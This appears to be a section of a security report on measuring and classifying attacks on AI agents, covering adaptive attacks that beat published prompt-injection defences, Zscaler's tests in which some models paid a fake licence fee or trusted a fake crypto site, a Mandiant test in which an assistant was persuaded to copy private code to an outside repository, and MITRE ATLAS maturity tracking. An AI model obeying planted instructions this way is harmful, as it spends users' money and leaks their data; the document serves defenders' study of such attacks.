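*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Automated and human attackers who adjusted to each defence after every failure got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

Two of the defences change the prompt, either by marking which text the model should trust or by repeating the user's request after the outside content. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but an adaptive attacker succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. In an online competition with over 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on the other.

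Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten at all, so they gave their attackers a lot of computing power and deliberately left open how many resources the attacks required. A defence that failed their test might still deter a criminal with little time. They also tested each defence separately, whereas a real product may combine several.

Later results for defences outside the model are more encouraging, but limited. In their small test, Narisetty and colleagues wrote an attack against Progent, the rule-based check on tool calls, and Progent withstood it. But Progent let through more than a fifth of the agent data injections, so a defence that withstands one class of attack may still be weak against another.

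Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues as a reason to prefer adaptive tests. Its auto mode requires an attacker to defeat two separate checks. The result of 0 successful attacks in 129 scenarios would be more persuasive if attackers had made more than ten attempts per scenario, especially if they had practised on auto mode itself.

### Zscaler's test of 26 models

Most of these tests use invented websites and emails, but the security company Zscaler used two malicious sites it had found online. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes tests of an agent with a browser and a payment tool, run with 26 models in an isolated environment without real money. This agent could act on what it read, unlike those in the 5,200 web-page trials.

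One site imitated the documentation of a software package and included instructions for agents to pay $3 for a licence. Four models paid: two versions of Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the newer Gemini 3 Flash. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency, and two models classified it as genuine.

In the two mistakes, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it was shown alongside other pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was shown alone. No model accepted the fake site when the official site was there for comparison. An operator could therefore give an agent a list of official addresses for the services it uses.

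Zscaler, which sells protection against such sites, says the results demonstrate "measurable real-world impact". The tests show that real malicious text can work on some models in a laboratory. The company doesn't give the number of runs per model, so a model that paid once might refuse the next time. The agent also had no spending limit. Two websites are too few to rank models or show a trend between generations.

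### How exposure can rise while the success rate falls

An operator's losses depend on more than the model:

> expected loss = planted instructions read × attack success rate × damage per success

Suppose a company's assistant reads 100,000 outside messages and pages a month, and one in 10,000 contains a planted instruction. If 5% of those 10 instructions succeed, the company can expect one successful attack every two months. The assistant can only read and send mail, and a typical leak costs $2,000, so the expected loss is $1,000 a month.

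Two years later, the company has a better model, and only 0.5% of planted instructions succeed. But the assistant now works for every department and reads 5 million items a month. If planted instructions are as common as before, 500 of those items contain one, and 2.5 attacks succeed. The assistant can also pay invoices, which raises the typical damage to $20,000.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
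| Planted instructions read per month | 10 | 500 |
| Attack success rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Successful attacks per month | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Damage per success | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss per month | $1,000 | $50,000 |

The model is now ten times harder to attack, but successful attacks are five times as frequent and the expected loss is fifty times as high. To bring the loss back to $1,000 by improving the model alone, the company would need to reduce the attack success rate to 0.01%, and confirming a rate that low would take about 30,000 independent attempts, all of which failed. If the company instead kept the same model and limited the assistant's permissions so that a successful attack again cost $2,000, the expected loss would fall to $5,000 a month.

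## Recording how mature each attack is and revising the classification

A tracker should distinguish an attack that has worked once in a laboratory from one that criminals use. MITRE, the US non-profit that also maintains the CWE list, has a scale for this in ATLAS, its public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. ATLAS is organised by tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting in or taking data out. Under each tactic it lists techniques for achieving that aim, and sub-techniques, which are more specific variants. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three maturity levels for techniques in September 2025:

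- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that the technique works in a research setting.
- **Demonstrated:** someone has shown that it works in a security exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident that targeted an AI system.

### What moves a technique up

| Evidence | Level | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| An altered picture jailbreaks a small open model in a laboratory | Feasible | The same attack on a realistic system |
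| Trail of Bits gets Google products to follow text that appears when they shrink a picture | Demonstrated | An attacker using such a picture against someone else |
| Tenet's false error reports fool agents at real organisations | Demonstrated | The same attack by someone other than a researcher |
| A criminal group uses prompt injection against coding assistants | Realized | Nothing, because this is the highest level |

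The last case comes from Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), which summarises a report by Google's security company Mandiant. In March 2026 Mandiant responded to incidents linked to TeamPCP, a group that stole AI service credentials. Its methods included prompt injection against coding assistants and against security scanners built on language models.

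The same article describes a test in which Mandiant convinced a company's internal AI assistant that it was taking part in authorised security testing. The testers also gave it an access token for an outside GitHub repository they controlled. GitHub was an approved site, so the assistant could copy the company's private code there. The system was realistic and the leak was serious, but the attack counts only as demonstrated because Mandiant was testing the company's defences.

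An attack can reach "Realized", the highest maturity level in ATLAS, without succeeding. The scam page with hidden text aimed at ad-checking systems arguably qualifies, although nobody has confirmed that the text worked on one. "Realized" is therefore a weaker label than "realized harm" in the Agent Incident Registry. A tracker should record use, success and harm in separate columns.

The maturity level also depends on how broadly the classification defines a technique. If all prompt injection shares one entry, a single criminal attack by email raises the level for injection through images and audio as well. Recording a separate level for each input channel avoids this.

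Attacks with several steps need their own maturity level, separate from those of their steps. In its OpenClaw report, MITRE rated data theft through an agent's tools as realized, but prompt injection and memory poisoning as only demonstrated. A complete attack can't be more mature than its least mature step. It may be less mature, because attackers may have used each step separately but never together.

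The report also recommends using maturity as a proxy for how likely an attack is in the real world. Maturity is a poor proxy because a single incident is enough for the highest level, and the definitions have no rule for lowering a level after suppliers fix the flaw. The level shows the strongest evidence so far, but not how often the attack happens or whether it still works. A useful record therefore also includes the date of the latest evidence, the affected product and version, and any fix.

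### From 30 techniques to 101

| ATLAS release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 (version 5.0.0) | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 (version 5.1.0) | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 (version 2026.05) | 101 | about 69 | 57 |

The first row comes from a copy of the release notes by MITRE (2021), and the second from a copy of the 2025 updates page. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives the November figures. The count of 101 techniques comes from an outside copy of the data file by MITRE (2026), dated 27 May, and the count of 57 case studies comes from CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. Anyone who publishes these numbers should check them against MITRE's own repository, which may have later releases with higher totals.

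The number of sub-techniques in the last row is an inference. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, says ATLAS has 170 techniques and 57 case studies. If that 170 includes sub-techniques and refers to the same release as the last row, 69 of them are sub-techniques. Comparing the 170 with the 66 techniques of September 2025 would overstate the growth in techniques as 158% instead of 53%.

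A longer list of techniques mainly shows that people have catalogued more, so its growth doesn't measure how much more dangerous AI systems have become. ATLAS gained 18 techniques, or 27%, between September and November 2025. Version 5.0.0 added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques, all about agents or language models, but only one case study. MITRE developed the agent entries with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents.

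Zenity reports that it also contributed five techniques and a case study to the first release of 2026. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase helped update and expand ATLAS with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. This made the catalogue more useful, but its growth partly reflects how much time these companies could spare and which products they know.

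A case study does not have to involve a criminal. Four of the 24 case studies added between September 2025 and May 2026 are the OpenClaw cases, which all came from researchers. Zenity's case study, SesameOp, describes malicious software that used OpenAI's Assistants service to receive commands. The attack used AI rather than targeting it, so it would not belong in a tracker of new entry points.

The number of techniques an attacker uses is a poor measure of danger. Anthropic mapped the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity onto ATT&CK, MITRE's older and broader catalogue of attackers' methods. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Where in an attack they used AI was often more informative than the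 number of techniques.

### How quickly ATLAS responds

MITRE can react quickly. Its OpenClaw report is dated 9 February 2026, 15 days after the first of the report's four cases (25 January). In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) explains that the team mapped the cases onto ATLAS to find the techniques that many attack paths depend on.

The team could work quickly partly because some of the entries already existed. For example, changing an agent's configuration had been in ATLAS since September 2025. The report lists countermeasures as still under investigation for three techniques, including configuration changes and escape from the agent's isolated environment.

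The response took two to three months from OpenClaw's release, which Adversa AI dates to November 2025. Responses to most new abilities have taken longer. For example, ChatGPT gained memory in February 2024, and ATLAS added memory poisoning 19 months later. Anyone who quotes a response time should therefore give both the starting event and the end point, since a report, a new catalogue entry and a tested countermeasure can arrive months apart.

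ATLAS has since moved to monthly releases, as Cunningham and Dotter announced in May 2026. MITRE lists 18 earlier updates from June 2021 to October 2025, an average of one every three months, with a seven-month gap in 2024. On a monthly schedule, a finished entry waits a few weeks at most to be published. The schedule doesn't shorten the time it takes someone to discover and report an attack, and analysts have to distinguish between up to twelve versions a year.

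### How other lists divide the same attacks

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranks the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection came first in 2023 and, as Vectra AI's *Prompt injection explained* notes, again in the 2025 edition. Other entries changed more:

- Insecure plugin design and model theft lost their own entries.
- System prompt leakage and weaknesses in retrieval systems gained entries.
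- Training data poisoning became data and model poisoning.
- Denial of service became unbounded consumption, which also covers running up a victim's bill.

For 2026, OWASP added a separate list for agentic applications, with entries for hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory and insecure messages between agents. Both lists stop at ten entries, so their length can't show whether the number of risks is growing. A risk that disappears from a list may have ranked eleventh or become part of another entry.

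The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning sorts attacks by the attacker's means and objective. For generative systems, it separates supply chain attacks, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection. It discusses agent security but doesn't give attacks on agents their own class.

CWE classifies the developer's mistake. In 2018 it added a type for altered inputs that fool recognition software (CWE-1039). In 2024 it added one for failing to check a generative model's output (CWE-1426) and, a few months later, the type for prompt injection. In 2025 it added one for insecure model settings (CWE-1434).

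The table shows one reasonable way to place three attacks in these schemes:

| Attack | OWASP, language models (2025) | OWASP, agents (2026) | NIST (2025) | ATLAS | CWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email makes an assistant forward private mail | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection, then exfiltration through a tool | CWE-1427, or CWE-74 as for EchoLeak |
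| A planted note redirects next month's invoices | Prompt injection | Memory and context poisoning | Indirect prompt injection | Context poisoning: memory | CWE-1427, with no type specific to memory |
| A skill contains a hidden instruction | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Supply chain attack or indirect prompt injection | Supply chain compromise | Depends on the mistake that let the skill in |

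The first two attacks fall under one heading in OWASP's older list and two separate headings in its newer one. If an analyst switched lists in 2026, memory poisoning would appear to have started that year. The third attack shows a different problem, because "supply chain" describes how the instruction arrived and "prompt injection" describes what it did to the model.

A search for AI-specific vulnerability types can easily miss ordinary flaws in agents. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) lists four OpenClaw vulnerabilities, nicknamed "Claw Chain", under information exposure, access control and privilege management. Those types may well be right, but only the product's name then shows that an agent is involved.

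Even within one catalogue, the same attack can fit more than one category. The false "Read More" button that makes an agent buy a product fits AI Agent Clickbait, which covers web pages that lure agents into unintended clicks. It also fits AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, which covers false content planted where an agent will use it. Zenity calls clickbait against agents a new class of attack, but by the three questions for recognising a new class, a page with a planted instruction is familiar prompt injection, while the false button is agent data injection.

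The catalogues have also begun to overlap. According to *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), ATT&CK added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents in its release of 13 October 2026. Adding ATLAS and ATT&CK records together would now count some attacks twice.

### Revising categories without breaking a series

MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April explains that ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment on 28 April 2026. On a chart of attacks by tactic, Defense Evasion would drop to zero that day, even though attackers' behavior had not changed. The ATLAS release of 27 May still used the old name, so MITRE's two catalogues disagreed. A tracker can revise its own categories without creating such gaps if it does four things.

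**A tracker should keep dated versions of its classification.** ATT&CK preserves its past releases, and MITRE's *Version History* lists their start and end dates. ATT&CK's change log separates revoked entries, which another entry replaces, from deprecated ones, which have no replacement. Each event in a tracker should carry the version used to classify it. Old identifiers should never be reused, since a retired category can return. ATT&CK's October release restored a mobile phone technique last seen in version 11, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

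**An event may need several labels.** *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) points out that one action, seen in isolation, often fits more than one technique. For an AI attack, it makes sense to record the entry point, what the attacker planted, what the agent did and what harm followed. An analyst can then build a new category from these fields without rereading every case. For example, "email", "forged sender" and "payment" would identify an agent data injection even if the tracker had no such category when the case was entered. Totals must still count events, not labels, or an event with three labels would be counted three times.

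Each revision should include a mapping from old labels to new ones. For example, ATLAS renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation in September 2025. Software can convert a renamed label if its meaning stayed the same, but a plugin is only one kind of tool, so someone has to check the scope of this one first. Merged categories are also easy to convert, but split categories are harder because the old label doesn't show which new one applies.

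A mapping should also state who made it. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) covers 333 ATT&CK techniques, 33 of which MITRE had officially linked to ATLAS. The researchers linked the other 300 only at the level of tactics and labelled those links as their own inferences. Without that label, readers could mistake nine tenths of the mapping for MITRE's.

When a category is split, someone has to go back to the original cases and relabel them. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) calls having several experts relabel a complete dataset impractical because of cost and time, and uses language models instead. Another option is to relabel only a random sample, which can also show how often a model's labels are wrong.

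Suppose a tracker has 400 cases from 2026 under "prompt injection through tools" and wants to separate planted instructions from forged data. Two people independently recode 100 randomly chosen cases, settle their disagreements and find 30 with forged data. The best estimate for the full set is

> 400 × 30 ÷ 100 = 120 cases

with a 95% range of about 89 to 151. If the tracker then records 150 such cases in 2027, the apparent increase of 25% could be sampling error. Recoding more of the old cases would narrow the range, and the comparison should wait until someone has done so.

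Maturity levels can change whenever new evidence appears, because each change is dated. Categories are better revised on a fixed schedule, perhaps once a year, so that most comparisons stay within one version of the classification.

### From a new ability to its first malicious use

Dated maturity records can help us estimate how long defenders usually have to respond. In the table, malicious use means use by someone other than a researcher. Each date is the latest that the event could have first happened, since earlier cases may be unpublished or missing from the record.

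| Class | Ability released | First demonstration | First demonstration on a product | First confirmed malicious use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in web pages and other outside content | February 2023, Bing Chat | February 2023 | 2023, Bing Chat | March 2026, TeamPCP |
| Instructions that appear when software shrinks a picture | September 2023, image input in ChatGPT | August 2025 | August 2025, Google products | None published by October 2026 |
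| False notes in memory | February 2024, ChatGPT | May 2024 | May 2024, ChatGPT | Only "demonstrated" in MITRE's report of February 2026 |
| Malicious skills | October 2025, Agent Skills | January 2026 | January 2026, OpenClaw | February 2026, OpenClaw |
| Self-spreading prompts | 2023, AutoGen | 2024, Morris II | 2025, AgentHopper | None published by October 2026 |
| Agent data injection | March 2023, ChatGPT plugins | July 2026 | July 2026, Claude in Chrome and others | None reported by July 2026 |

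The two classes with confirmed malicious use took about 37 and 4 months to reach that stage. Their average, 20.5 months, is a bad forecast because it leaves out the four classes that attackers aren't known to have used, and those may take the longest.

Suppose a tracker follows five classes. Attackers first used three of them 12, 24 and 36 months after the relevant ability came out, and have not yet used the other two after 30 and 40 months. The mean of the three known lags is 24 months, which is too low because it leaves out the two unused classes. Counting those two as if attackers first used them today raises the mean to 28.4 months, which is still too low because their real lags will be longer than 30 and 40 months.

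The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival times, takes the unused classes into account for as long as someone has watched them. At each month in which a class is first used, it multiplies the share still unused by

> 1 − d ÷ n

- **d** is the number of classes that attackers first used in that month.
- **n** is the number of classes still unused and under observation just before.

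| Months since release | Under observation (n) | First used (d) | Share still unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 24 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 30 | 3 | 0 (observation of one class ends) | 60% |
| 36 | 2 | 1 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| 40 | 1 | 0 (observation of the last class ends) | 30% |

The median is 36 months, the first point at which the share of classes still unused falls to half or less. That is a year longer than the mean of the realized cases. The class watched for 30 months affects the result even though nobody attacked it, because it counts among those still unused at 12 and 24 months. It leaves the calculation after month 30 because its later outcome is unknown.

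With so few classes, one event can change the median considerably. If attackers had used the fourth class in month 30, the median would be 30 months instead of 36. The method also assumes that the reasons a class stops being observed are unrelated to how dangerous it is. If a tracker stops checking the attacks that seem harmless, the estimate will be too short.

For the six real classes, the share that attackers have not yet used never falls below 55% in the 40 months on record, so the median time to first use can't be calculated yet. Memory poisoning counts for only 24 months because its maturity level dates from February 2026, and an attacker may have used it since.

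The result also depends on how the tracker defines a class. The malicious OpenClaw skills that the scanning service VirusTotal found in February 2026 carried ordinary malware, such as backdoors and programs that steal passwords. They show that attackers use skills to deliver malicious code, but not that anyone has used a skill that does harm through its text alone. If the tracker treats these as separate classes, the lag for skills that deliver malicious code is still four months, and skills that do harm through text alone are listed with the other classes that have no confirmed attack.
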